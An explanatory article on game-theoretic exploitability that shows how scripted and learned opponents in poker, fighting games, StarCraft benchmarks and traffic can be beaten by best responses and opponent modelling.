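# How predictable scripted and learned opponents are exploited, in games and in automated driving

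## Policies, best responses and what exploitability means

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, a player is exploitable if someone who knows how it plays can win more from it than sound play would allow. This matters for computer players because a program usually keeps playing the same way. Some programs follow rules written by a person (scripted opponents), and others follow behaviour learned in training (learned opponents). Either kind can lose, sometimes badly, to an adversary that works out its patterns and chooses the best reply to them. Researchers have studied the problem in poker, chess, Go and video games, and also on the road, where drivers and pedestrians can learn to anticipate how automated vehicles behave.

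### Games and policies

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them at each point, and a payoff for every player when play ends. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a software library of games for research on learning agents, sets out the vocabulary. A history is the full sequence of actions since the start, including card deals and dice rolls, which count as the actions of an extra player called chance. Chess and Go have perfect information because every player can see the whole history. Poker players see only their own cards, the cards on the table and the betting so far, so they have to treat every deal consistent with those facts as the same situation.

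A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a player could face. (Game theorists usually call this a "strategy".) A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each situation, while a stochastic policy may spread it over several actions. A policy covers every situation that could arise, including those that never come up in a given match, which is one reason why watching a player for a long time may not reveal its policy.

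Games in which both sides move at once fit the same description. In rock-paper-scissors, one player could write down a choice and hide it, and the other could then do the same. The order makes no difference because neither player can see the other's choice. Rock-paper-scissors is therefore formally a small game of imperfect information, which matters for predictability.

In a zero-sum game, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game has no such constraint. Traffic is general-sum, since two cars that collide both lose.

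### Best responses and equilibrium

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the loser of each round pays the winner one point, and that nothing changes hands when both make the same choice. Take an opponent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An adversary that knows these frequencies can work out what each of its own actions earns:

| Adversary plays | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Average per round |
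|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1/4 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1/4 |

A *best response* to a policy is a policy that earns the most against it. Here the best response is to always play paper, which earns 1/4 a round. Mixing in other actions can't help, because the mixture would earn a weighted average of the figures in the last column, which can't exceed the largest of them. Bigger games may have several best responses, but by the same reasoning at least one is always deterministic.

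The best response to always playing paper is always playing scissors, which earns 1 a round. Scissors loses to rock and rock loses to paper, so players who keep switching to best responses will cycle forever unless they reach a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one, provided the players may randomise. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, as Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In it, both players choose each action with probability 1/3.

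Choosing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is the only strategy that an adversary cannot exploit. Suppose a player chooses them with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$. Against this player, paper earns $r - s$ on average, rock earns $s - p$, and scissors earns $p - r$. These payoffs add up to zero, so either all three are zero, which requires $r = p = s = 1/3$, or at least one is positive and the adversary can profit by playing that action.

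In a two-player zero-sum game, a player that follows an equilibrium policy receives at least the game value on average, no matter who the opponent is or what it knows. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) states this guarantee and defines the game value as the expected payoff when both sides play optimally. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and an equilibrium player averages exactly 0 against any opponent, including the rock-heavy one in the table. In most games, an equilibrium player can average more than the game value, because an opponent can make mistakes that reduce its own payoff even against equilibrium play.

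### A frozen opponent is part of the environment

Against the rock-heavy opponent, rock, paper and scissors have fixed average payoffs of 0, 1/4 and −1/4. An adversary only has to find the move with the highest average, and it can do this without guessing the opponent's intentions.

This carries over to games of any size as long as the opponent is *frozen*, meaning that its policy does not change while an adversary trains or plays against it. A frozen opponent is like the chance player, which represents random events such as the shuffle of a deck. Both follow fixed probabilities, though the opponent's are more complicated and depend on the situation. The adversary can therefore treat the opponent's moves as part of the environment's randomness, with each action leading to each possible next situation with a probability that stays the same from one match to the next. In the terms of Lanctot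 and colleagues, finding a best response then reduces to solving a form of Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a single agent acting in an uncertain world. The adversary can try any reinforcement-learning algorithm (a method that learns from reward by trial and error) on this problem.

A frozen player can still react to its opponent. A poker program that bluffs more often after its opponent has folded twice is frozen if that rule never changes. The adversary can learn the rule and fold twice on purpose to trigger the bluffs.

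The reduction still holds when information is hidden. A best-responding poker player knows how the frozen opponent bets with each possible hand, but not which hand the opponent holds. Because it knows how likely each hand was to produce a given bet, it can revise the odds after every bet with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Timbers and colleagues build an adversary that draws possible hands for the opponent from exactly these revised odds. They do not let it search with the true cards face up, because it would then know more than a best response may know.

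An opponent is harder to exploit when it learns too. The payoffs of the adversary's actions then change while the adversary is still measuring them, and many learning algorithms are no longer guaranteed to converge. Anyone who releases a fixed program gives adversaries the easier problem of practising against an opponent that doesn't change.

### Exploitability and NashConv

With the equilibrium value as a baseline, the size of the weakness becomes a number. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, give the definition for a single policy in a two-player zero-sum game. Written for player 1's policy $\pi_1$, with $u_2$ for player 2's expected payoff and $v_2^*$ for player 2's equilibrium value, it reads

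$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1) = \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2') - v_2^*.$$

A policy's exploitability is the adversary's average winnings when it plays its best response, minus what it would have earned at equilibrium. In games where one seat is better than the other, the subtraction removes the loss that a player in the worse seat would take even with perfect play. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero for an equilibrium policy.

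For rock-paper-scissors the baseline is 0, so a policy's exploitability is the largest of $r - s$, $s - p$ and $p - r$. The rock-heavy opponent's exploitability is 1/4. Always playing paper wins an average of 1/4 a round against that opponent, but its own exploitability is 1, the highest possible. Over 1,000 rounds, the paper player can expect to win 250 if the opponent doesn't change, but would lose 1,000 if the opponent switched to scissors for all of them. The equilibrium player breaks even on average in either case. Li and Huang describe a similar tradeoff in poker, where equilibrium play is safe but can forgo most of the money that could be won from a flawed opponent. Some methods win part of that money while capping the player's own exploitability.

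Published figures often describe a whole set of policies, one for each player, rather than a single policy. The usual measure is *NashConv*, the sum over all players of what each would gain by switching to a best response while the others stay as they are:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \Big],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player $i$. It is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium.

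When the always-paper player faces the rock-heavy one, the paper player is already best-responding and gains nothing by changing. The rock-heavy player loses 1/4 a round and would win 1 by switching to scissors, a gain of 5/4. NashConv is therefore 5/4, which is also the sum of the two exploitabilities, 1 and 1/4. The two totals are always equal in a two-player zero-sum game, because the players' current payoffs sum to zero and so do their equilibrium values. Timbers and colleagues point out that this is useful in practice, because one can compute the total for a pair of policies without first solving the game to find its value.

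Authors use "exploitability" both for NashConv and for NashConv divided by the number of players. Lanctot and colleagues use the divided form in *OpenSpiel*, as do Timbers and colleagues, and Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. The 2017 paper that Lanctot wrote with Zambaldi uses the word for the undivided sum in two-player games, as does *Easy as ABCs* (2024). The pair above has an exploitability of 5/8 with the division and 5/4 without it, and neither number is the exploitability of either player alone. Dividing makes sense when both seats use the same policy in a symmetric game. Two copies of the rock-heavy player have a NashConv of 1/2, and half of that is 1/4, the exploitability of one copy. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which definition each one uses. For this reason, *Multi-agent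 Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduces earlier experiments, converts everything to the divided form.

Published poker figures confirm the factor of two. In two-player no-limit hold'em, one player must put in half a big blind before seeing any action and the other a full big blind. For a player that folds every hand, Timbers and colleagues give a NashConv of 1.50 big blinds, the sum of the losses in the two seats. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a poker program of that name, describes a loss of 3 big blinds a game as four times the loss from folding every hand, which puts the loss from folding at 0.75. This figure is half as large because it averages the same losses over the two seats.

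Exploitability in this sense applies to two-player zero-sum games, where whatever the adversary wins the other player loses. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) extends rock-paper-scissors to five moves and adds a bonus of half a point to both players for some pairs of moves and a penalty of half a point to both for the others. Against a player who always chooses rock, a selfish adversary, which maximizes its own payoff, picks the move called Spock, earning 1.5 and leaving the rock player with −0.5. A spiteful adversary, which minimizes the other player's payoff, picks paper, earning only 0.5 but leaving the rock player with −1.5. In a zero-sum game these two goals would be equivalent. When they differ, the amount a best-responding adversary wins no longer measures how much its victim loses, and an equilibrium policy also loses its guarantee.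 NashConv in such games measures only distance from equilibrium.

### Predictable, exploitable and weak

A player can be predictable, exploitable or weak without being the other two, though people who talk about beating computer opponents tend to confuse these properties. A player is predictable if others can tell what it will do next. It is exploitable if a best-responding adversary can win more than the game value against it. It is weak if it does badly against the opponents it ordinarily meets.

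Exploitability is measured against an adversary that knows the policy but not the outcomes of the policy's random draws. An equilibrium player at rock-paper-scissors could publish its policy, and opponents still couldn't predict its next throw and its exploitability would remain zero.

In games of perfect information, an optimal player can make even its next move public without becoming exploitable. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by minimax search looks ahead through every continuation, assumes that its opponent will always pick the reply that hurts it most, and chooses the move with the best result on that assumption. The policy is deterministic, so someone with a copy of the program could predict every reply, but they still could not beat it, because tic-tac-toe is a draw with correct play and the program always plays correctly. Concealing a move has value only where a player must act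 without seeing what the other has done, as in rock-paper-scissors, where any deterministic policy has an exploitability of 1. This safety depends on the program being optimal, and chess programs cannot search to the end of the game from the opening position. If a deterministic chess program loses once, its opponent can win repeatedly by replaying the same moves.

Playing randomly does not in itself protect a player from exploitation. Nobody can reliably predict the rock-heavy player's next throw, but it still loses 1/4 a round. In a version of no-limit hold'em with a short menu of bets, Timbers and colleagues report a NashConv of 8.80 big blinds a game for a player that chooses uniformly at random among its legal actions. The figure is only 1.50 for a player that folds every hand, which is about as predictable as a player can be. The random player does worse because it keeps putting chips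 into pots it should not contest.

Damer and Gini consider an agent that uses the digits of π as its source of randomness. It might, for example, skip zeros and play rock on the digits 1 to 3, paper on 4 to 6 and scissors on 7 to 9. Its throws would begin rock, rock, paper, rock, paper, scissors, and the entire sequence would be fixed in advance. The policy has an exploitability of 1 if it is treated as a fixed sequence, but 0 if it is treated as an even mixture, which is how it looks to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Damer and Gini recommend treating such an agent as the mixture, since no predictor can consider every rule of this kind. That seems right for an adversary that has only the record of play, but it would be poor advice for one that had obtained the source code, which is a real possibility with software.

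Weakness is also different from exploitability, because it depends on which opponents a player faces. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament full of players who favor rock, someone who always plays paper finishes well ahead of the equilibrium player, who breaks even on average against everyone. This happens even though always playing paper is as exploitable as a policy can be and the equilibrium policy is the only one that can't be exploited.

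Strong players can also be highly exploitable in practice. Moravčík and colleagues report on four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including top entries from 2016. An adversary using a limited search for good replies could beat each of them by more than 3 big blinds a game, so each would have lost far less to it by folding every hand. Programs of this type lost to expert humans at the time by much smaller margins. Claudico, which Moravčík and colleagues cite as an example, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 0.091 big blinds a game, which commentators considered a huge margin. Unlike the professionals, who were playing good poker, the search was designed to find the weaknesses of the particular program it faced.

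Match results can likewise understate how exploitable a learned player is. In Leduc poker, a research game with a six-card deck, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 episodes with a standard reinforcement-learning method called A2C. It lost 0.72 a game to a program that plays close to equilibrium. Its NashConv was 4.78, so a best-responding adversary would win 2.39 a game from it, averaged over the two seats, more than three times what the near-equilibrium program won. A player choosing uniformly at random had a NashConv of 4.74, so the trained agent was very slightly more exploitable than random play.

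Exploitability doesn't measure how hard it is to find a best response, because it is defined against an adversary that already has one. This limitation is most visible in games that end only in a win, a loss or a draw. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. A best-responding adversary wins every game against both, so both are maximally exploitable. Yet the strong program would beat nearly everyone it met, and an adversary might need an enormous amount of practice to find the line that defeats it.

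## How scripted opponents are exploited

Enemies in video games have long followed hand-written rules, usually a finite-state machine or a behaviour tree. Nair and Karim (2026), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, claim that experienced players learn to exploit the enemies' patterns within minutes. They didn't time any players, but a small example makes the claim easy to believe.

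### A guard with four states

A *finite-state machine* consists of a fixed list of states, a behaviour for each state, and rules for moving between them. The character is always in exactly one state. Here is a machine for a guard with a sword and 100 points of health:

| State | What the guard does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Walks back and forth at its post | Player comes within 10 metres: chase |
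| Chase | Runs at the player | Player within 2 metres: attack. Player beyond 15 metres: patrol |
| Attack | Raises its sword for half a second, swings, then takes a second to recover | Player beyond 2 metres after the recovery: chase |
| Retreat | Runs to its post without fighting | Arrival at the post, where it heals completely: patrol |

The guard also switches to retreat from any other state as soon as its health falls below 30.

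A player meeting this guard for the first time will probably take a few hits. The player may then notice that the guard raises its sword only when somebody is within arm's length, and always brings it down half a second later, whether or not anybody is still there. Stepping in and out a few times confirms this. The player can then repeatedly step in, wait for the sword to go up, step back so that it misses, and step in again to hit the guard while it recovers. If each hit removes 10 points, eight hits bring the guard down to 20 and it runs for its post. It doesn't fight back on the way, so the player can finish it with two more hits from behind. The guard heals completely if it reaches its post, but it follows anyone who stays within 15 metres, so the player can lead it far away before starting the fight.

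The player wins without taking any more damage, and without knowing how to block or handle an unfamiliar attack. The same routine would get the player hit if the guard sometimes faked a swing. It works here because the attack state forms a loop. Each pass returns the guard to where it started with 10 points less health, while the player loses none. The player needs to find only one such loop, which is easier than working out the whole script from the guard's behaviour.

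A *behaviour tree* organises similar rules by priority. Many times a second, the game starts at the top of the tree and runs the first branch whose condition holds. The guard's branches, in order, might be to run home if its health is below 30, swing if the player is within 2 metres, run at the player if within 10 metres, and otherwise patrol. Designers can add a branch without rewriting the transitions between the others, which helps when a character has dozens of behaviours. This version of the guard gives up a chase at 10 metres rather than 15, because the tree doesn't record whether the guard was already chasing. The player's routine works equally well against this guard, provided it still finishes every swing it starts.

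### When a memorised sequence is enough

The player in this example still has to watch the sword. In a deterministic game even that is unnecessary. Write $s_t$ for the complete state of the game at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the player's action. If the game contains no randomness, and the opponent's script always gives the same reply in the same state, then

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t)$$

for some fixed function $F$ that combines the rules of the game with the script. The starting state and the player's actions therefore fix the whole game. As with a deterministic chess program, a list of actions that wins once will win every time from the same start. Engineers call a controller *open-loop* if it plays out a sequence like this without looking at the results, and *closed-loop* if its actions depend on what it observes.

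Learning algorithms can end up with such sequences too. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, studied the fighting game Street Fighter II, where both the emulator and the built-in opponents are deterministic. They report that an agent trained only against the built-in opponents settles into a fixed pattern and becomes a "quasi-open-loop controller", no more useful than a recorded string of button presses. As evidence they cite a 2023 GitHub project rather than their own experiments. SourcePulse's *street-fighter-ai*, a short summary of that project, reports a 100% win rate in the first round against the final boss, starting from one saved position, and mentions overfitting. An agent could overfit to one position and still react to the screen, so the win rate doesn't establish open-loop play. Hiding the screen from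 the agent and checking whether it still wins would test this directly.

In *SMACv2* (2022), Ellis, Cook and colleagues ran roughly this test in the strategy game StarCraft II. They used SMAC, a set of 14 small battles that was then a popular benchmark for training teams of agents. A separate agent controls each friendly unit and sees only what is near that unit. The game controls the enemy, and each battle always starts with the same units in the same places (*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, 2019). Ellis and colleagues trained ordinary agents and restricted ones, which saw only the time step, their own identity number and a list of the actions currently available to them. That list reveals a little about the battle, because a unit can attack only enemies within range.

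With MAPPO, a common training method, the restricted agents did as well as the ordinary ones in at least four battles. In others, such as one between 27 marines and 30, they did much worse than the ordinary agents but still won often. A second method, QMIX, found good restricted policies in some battles where MAPPO had not, and both methods failed in only four battles. In a fully deterministic battle, some fixed sequence of actions is always as good as any other policy, so in those four either some randomness remained or training failed to find the sequence. Training was certainly part of the problem in another battle, where MAPPO's restricted agents learned nothing while QMIX's did well.

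Ellis and colleagues also trained a network to predict, from the time step alone, a fully informed QMIX team's estimate of its future reward. For most of a battle, the typical error was only 5 to 10% of the average estimate.

The enemy units in these battles followed a single command, written by hand into each map file, to advance towards a point near the friendly units and attack whatever they met on the way. Researchers had thought the units were controlled by StarCraft's built-in AI, set to "very difficult", but it apparently never gave them any orders. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that, in three of the battles, changing the difficulty while keeping the random seed constant left the rewards of randomly acting agents identical to at least ten decimal places. By 2022 the best published methods were winning nearly every game in most of these battles, and some of that success required little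 more than repeating a sequence of actions.

### Meeting a different opponent

An agent that has learned one script's weakness won't necessarily do well against another script. *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* (Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers, 2026) measured how much win rates dropped against new opponents in Street Fighter II. The agents played the character Ryu and trained for 10 million steps against the game's own Ryu, at difficulty levels 1 to 8. They differed in how often they made a decision. The game runs at 60 frames a second, so an agent with an interval of 60 frames picked an action and kept it up for a full second before looking at the screen again. Some agents had random intervals, and others learned to choose their own. After training, each agent played 100 games against Ryu and 20 against each of eleven characters it had not trained against. The last column below shows the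 average win rate against those eleven.

| Frames between decisions | Wins against Ryu | Average wins against unseen characters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 14% |
| 8 | 89% | 11% |
| 16 | 100% | 7% |
| 60 | 100% | 10% |
| Random, 4 to 8 | 79% | 7% |
| Random, 4 to 16 | 80% | 33% |
| Agent's choice, 4 to 8 | 77% | 22% |
| Agent's choice, 4 to 16 | 83% | 25% |
| Agent's choice, 4 to 16 or 32 | 100% | 22% |

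An agent that reacted only once a second won all 100 games against Ryu, even though fighting games reward quick reactions. The built-in opponent was vulnerable to the same attack over and over, and long intervals between reactions make such repetition easier to learn. The agent won one game in ten against the other characters. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that twenty games per pairing give only a rough figure, but the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

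An agent trained from scratch against any one of the unseen characters could reach a 100% win rate against that character, so their difficulty levels, though mostly higher, don't seem to explain the result. Each character seems to have its own weakness. Nguyen and colleagues also took an agent trained on Ryu and trained it for 2 million more steps against each new character separately. It then won every game against Guile, Chun-Li and Blanka, but only 5% against Ken and Sagat. During retraining, it relied heavily on one special move at a time, and that move varied with the opponent.

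*PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern without any reinforcement learning. Teams of two play two-minute games in Minecraft against teams that run fixed code. In one game, which involves growing and cooking food, the strongest script harvests sweet berries, and the only script that beats it digs up berry bushes to plant potatoes. The researchers' own system, TactiCrafter, runs on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. After every game, TactiCrafter revises written notes on its tactics, how the game works, and what the opponents seem to be doing, without changing the model itself.

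To find out how specific those notes become, Schipper and colleagues had TactiCrafter play five matches against one script, then a sixth against every script, starting each sixth match from the same saved notes. They did this for every script in both of the benchmark's games and repeated the procedure three times. TactiCrafter outscored familiar scripts by an average of 1.53 points and trailed unfamiliar ones by 2.84. It won 47% of matches against familiar scripts and 38% against unfamiliar ones. The difference in win rate is weak evidence, since it rests on about 30 matches against familiar scripts and didn't appear in one of the two games. Some of the learning carried over, because TactiCrafter did better against an unfamiliar script than it had in a first match with no notes.

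A fixed script can be hard to beat. TactiCrafter won only 46% of its games over the full benchmark, although none of its opponents could adapt. That figure might well be higher with newer language models.

### What the usual remedies leave open

An obvious way to stop agents from relying on memorised sequences is to vary the starting position. SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement benchmark, draws new unit types and positions for every battle, and their open-loop agents could not learn a good policy on any of its maps. The enemy's behaviour stays the same, though, so an agent has to observe where the enemy is but can still learn how the enemy fights. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between varying the battle and varying the enemy's behaviour, and it keeps the battle fixed while changing how the enemy fights.

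Noise has much the same limitation. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) adds random errors to what the StarCraft agents observe, along with more varied starts, which makes a memorised sequence less useful but doesn't change the enemy's rules. Noise in the opponent's timing can also leave the weakness in place. If the guard waited a random time before each swing, a player who watched the sword could still step back, wait for it to fall, and win. In the Street Fighter experiments, the agent with random intervals of 4 to 16 frames did best against unseen characters, but the one with random intervals of 4 to 8 was among the worst, so randomness may not explain the better result.

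Using several scripts addresses the problem more directly. SMAC-HARD, another descendant of the StarCraft benchmark, mixes enemy scripts and switches between them at random, as *MARPO* (2025) describes. An adversary then needs either a policy that works against all the scripts or a way to tell which one it is facing. It may still learn to beat every script in the set, so it is worth holding some opponents back for testing, as *SLICR* (2026) does with its extension of SMAC-HARD. The scripts also have to differ in ways that prepare agents for new opponents. Training against eight difficulty levels of Ryu did not reliably prepare agents even for Ken, whose moves are very similar. Four of the nine agents in the table won 5% or less of their games against him.

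Wang and colleagues trained agents against past copies of themselves in 70% of games and against the built-in opponents in the other 30%. The copies draw their actions from learned probabilities, so the same inputs no longer always produce the same responses. The resulting agents were strong at close range but struggled against opponents who kept their distance and threw projectiles.

Another option is a character that changes its tactics during the fight. Nair and Karim used a language model, Mistral 7B, to direct a squad of five computer-controlled fighters. Every five seconds, the model received a summary of the fight and selected one of four tactics. Scripted bots stood in for human players. Against a bot that also switched tactics, the squad's win rate rose from 11% to 24%, but against an aggressive bot the squad did worse with the model than without it. The model selected the same tactic,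 surrounding the target, in 83.8% of 2,430 decisions, so a player who always expected it would have been right about five times in six. It isn't clear that the model's choices caused the improvement, because the squad that used the model had trained with extra rewards for carrying out each tactic and the comparison squad had not. Testing the same squad with a permanent order to surround the target would have helped to separate the effect of the model's choices from the effect of the training.

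### Readable opponents

Designers don't always want to remove these weaknesses. The half-second in which the guard raises its sword lets players see the blow coming, and in many action games much of the fun comes from working out an enemy's pattern and beating it.

How much predictability players like is less clear. Wang and colleagues assume that people enjoy opponents of about their own skill and get bored of repeated tactics. They trained some deliberately weak opponents for beginners, including one that mashes buttons. Six people tried the system, and on average they enjoyed it more when a language model chose opponents to suit them than when opponents were chosen at random. The study did not compare opponents that players could learn to predict with ones they couldn't.

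## Inferring an opponent's policy and intentions

A player can beat an opponent by noticing one useful habit, and opponent modelling does this systematically. *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains* (Nashed and Zilberstein, 2022) defines it as using prior knowledge and observations to predict agents whose internal states may be hidden. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the opponent, and an adversary that makes a wrong assumption can become very confident in a false model.

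The simplest way to model an opponent is to count its moves. In rock-paper-scissors, an adversary can tally the opponent's throws, treat the proportions as the opponent's policy, and play the best response. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes a version that starts the tally with some imaginary throws, divided equally among the three options, so that the first real throw doesn't determine the whole estimate. If the opponent draws each throw from the same fixed probabilities, the proportions will approach those probabilities. The same method works in any game of perfect information if the adversary keeps a separate tally for each situation, although a chess player may never see the same middle-game position twice.

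Hidden cards make tallies much less useful. Suppose a poker player holds a strong or a weak hand equally often and bets 60% of the time. The player may bet every strong hand and a fifth of the weak ones, so that five bets in six come from strong hands. Or it may bet 60% of both, so that a bet carries no information about its cards. An adversary that folds to every bet never sees those cards and can't tell the two policies apart, however long it plays. According to the 2025 paper, existing methods fail to model even frozen opponents accurately in some small two-player games.

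### Choosing between known types

An adversary can learn faster if it already has a list of policies the opponent might be using. Game theorists call these policies *types*, a term from John Harsanyi's 1960s work on players with private information. The adversary gives each type a prior probability and updates it with Bayes' rule after every action.

Take two types, a player that chooses uniformly at random and the rock-heavy player from the first section. Before the match the adversary considers them equally likely. Each rock is 1.5 times as likely from the rock-heavy player as from the uniform one (1/2 against 1/3), and each paper or scissors is only 0.75 times as likely (1/4 against 1/3). If the opponent throws six rocks in ten rounds, the odds in favour of the rock-heavy type become

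$$1 \times 1.5^6 \times 0.75^4 \approx 3.6,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 3.6/4.6, or about 0.78.

The adversary didn't need this calculation. It could have played paper from the start, since paper breaks even against the uniform player and beats the rock-heavy one on average. Beliefs about the opponent's type matter when the best reply depends on that type. If the list also contained a scissors-heavy player, paper would lose an average of 1/4 a round to it, and the adversary would want to rule that type out first. Observing six rocks, two papers and two scissors would largely rule it out, since that record is 16 times as likely from the rock-heavy player as from the scissors-heavy one.

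The probabilities settle faster when the types differ more. If the opponent really is the rock-heavy type, the evidence takes about 78 rounds on average to favour that type over the uniform one by 99 to 1. If the opponent always throws rock, the odds favouring an always-rock type over the uniform one triple every round and pass 99 to 1 after five. Scripted opponents tend to be deterministic, so they are easy to identify if their script is on the list. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, notes that a few observations are often enough when the true type, or something close to it, is on the list. An expert can write the types by hand, or a program can learn them from earlier opponents.

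If the opponent's true policy is not on the list, the update still favors one of the listed types. For example, an opponent that repeats rock, paper, rock, scissors forever has exactly the same throw frequencies as the rock-heavy player, so the adversary becomes increasingly certain that it faces that type. It plays paper every round and wins 1/4 a round on average, although it could win every round. The probabilities don't reveal the error because they only compare the listed types with each other.

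The theoretical results are partly reassuring. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) extends a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, under which players whose priors don't rule out the truth eventually predict play correctly. It also describes results showing that, in certain games, players with such beliefs can't both predict correctly and play optimally given what they believe. An adversary can run a statistical test of whether its favoured type fits the record at all. This would detect the repeating opponent if the test took the order of the throws into account. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) notes that there is still no full theory of what happens when type beliefs are wrong. The next section covers how to limit the resulting losses.

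### Goals and rewards

Nobody can list every way in which a person might cook a meal or drive through a junction. It may be easier to list what the person could be trying to achieve. *Inverse planning* assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals, and reasons backwards from the actions. A common way to formalise the assumption is

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\lambda Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\lambda Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

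Here $Q_g(s,a)$ is the total reward that someone with goal $g$ can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ is a rationality coefficient. When $\lambda$ is zero the person acts at random, and when it is large they nearly always take the best action. Each goal implies a probability for every action, so the observer can update beliefs about goals the same way it updated beliefs about types.

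Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, use a related method for a robot that helps someone cook. There are several sensible ways to make an omelette, so the robot keeps a set of policies for each dish and averages the probabilities they assign to an action to find how likely it is under that goal. The robot has a list of the possible dishes and assumes that the cook doesn't switch between them. Identifying the dish by watching can still be slow, because an action that is equally likely under two goals doesn't change their relative odds. For example, pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter.

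Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function itself, for instance as numerical weights on speed and on distance from other cars, and doesn't need a list of goals. The estimate is never unique without further assumptions. For example, a reward of zero for every outcome would make any behaviour optimal, so observations alone can't rule it out.

A more serious problem for an adversary is assuming that its opponent is competent. Nashed and Zilberstein object that most methods for recognising plans and goals assume an optimal agent and an accurate model of how it decides. If an observer concluded that the guard's goal was to protect its post, it would expect the guard to stop swinging at empty air after a few misses, but the scripted guard never stops. The better an observer thinks its opponent is at pursuing a goal, the less likely it is to predict mistakes it could exploit.

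In traffic, what a driver does also depends on what that driver expects from others. A car that slows down before a junction may have a patient driver, or a driver in a hurry who has concluded that the other car won't stop. *How Shall I Drive?* (Ren, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) describes a Waymo car that got stuck at an intersection because drivers on the other road never stopped completely, which it took to mean that they wanted to go first. In the paper's own model, a driver minimises a safety loss plus $c$ times a loss for failing to get across, so a larger $c$ means a more aggressive driver. The automated car estimates both the other driver's $c$ and that driver's estimate of the car's own $c$, choosing the pair of values that best explains the last observed movement.

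This requires strong assumptions about how the other driver plans. The car's algorithm assumes that the driver picks at random among the Nash equilibria of the game as the driver sees it, and that the driver believes the car does the same. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that either may plan differently.

### How many steps ahead an opponent reasons

*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) cites evidence that people rarely follow "I think that you think that I think" to its end, although equilibrium reasoning assumes they can. The paper uses a *level-k* model, in which this reasoning stops after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't reason about its opponents. A level-1 player responds as if everyone else were at level 0, a level-2 player responds as if everyone else were at level 1, and so on.

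If level-0 players of rock-paper-scissors always throw rock, level 1 throws paper, level 2 throws scissors, and level 3 throws rock again. The quantal version of the model uses the same formula as before to add mistakes. With a rationality coefficient of 1, a level-1 player throws paper 67% of the time, rock 24% and scissors 9%. With a coefficient of 3, it throws paper 95% of the time. An observer can treat each level as a type and update its beliefs after every move.

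The modeller must choose how level-0 players behave, and the predictions for every higher level depend on that choice. If unsophisticated players favour paper, the observer will mistake them for level-1 players who have thought about their opponent. This might do no harm while the game stays the same, since the predicted throw is still paper, but it could matter if the observer used the label to predict behaviour in a different situation. The model also assumes that every player believes all the others are exactly one level below them. Tian and colleagues let levels differ between people but keep each person's level fixed during an interaction, and they estimate levels and reward functions together. They report that this explained drivers' behaviour in recorded data better than a method that decides in advance who leads and who follows.

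### Probing and what it costs

Besides watching an opponent, an adversary can act to make it reveal its policy, which is called *probing*. The player who stepped in and out of the guard's reach to see when the guard raised its sword was probing, and so is a poker player who calls a bet mainly to see the other's cards.

Probing can't help against an opponent that ignores what others do. The rock-heavy player throws rock half the time whatever the adversary plays, so no choice of throws makes its record more informative. It helps when the opponent reacts and different candidate policies react differently. Ghose and colleagues look for situations in which this happens, which they call critical decision points. For each situation $s$ they add up the disagreement between every pair of goals,

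$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D(\bar\pi_i(\cdot \mid s), \bar\pi_j(\cdot \mid s)),$$

where $\bar\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)$ gives the probabilities of the person's next action if goal $i$ is the true one, and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. In the kitchen, a robot could finish the batter itself, so that the person has to reach for either the frying pan or the muffin tin. The robot plans several moves ahead and weighs what it would learn against progress on the meal. Ghose and colleagues also tried the method in a game of hide-and-seek, and report earlier and more accurate inference than comparison methods in both tasks.

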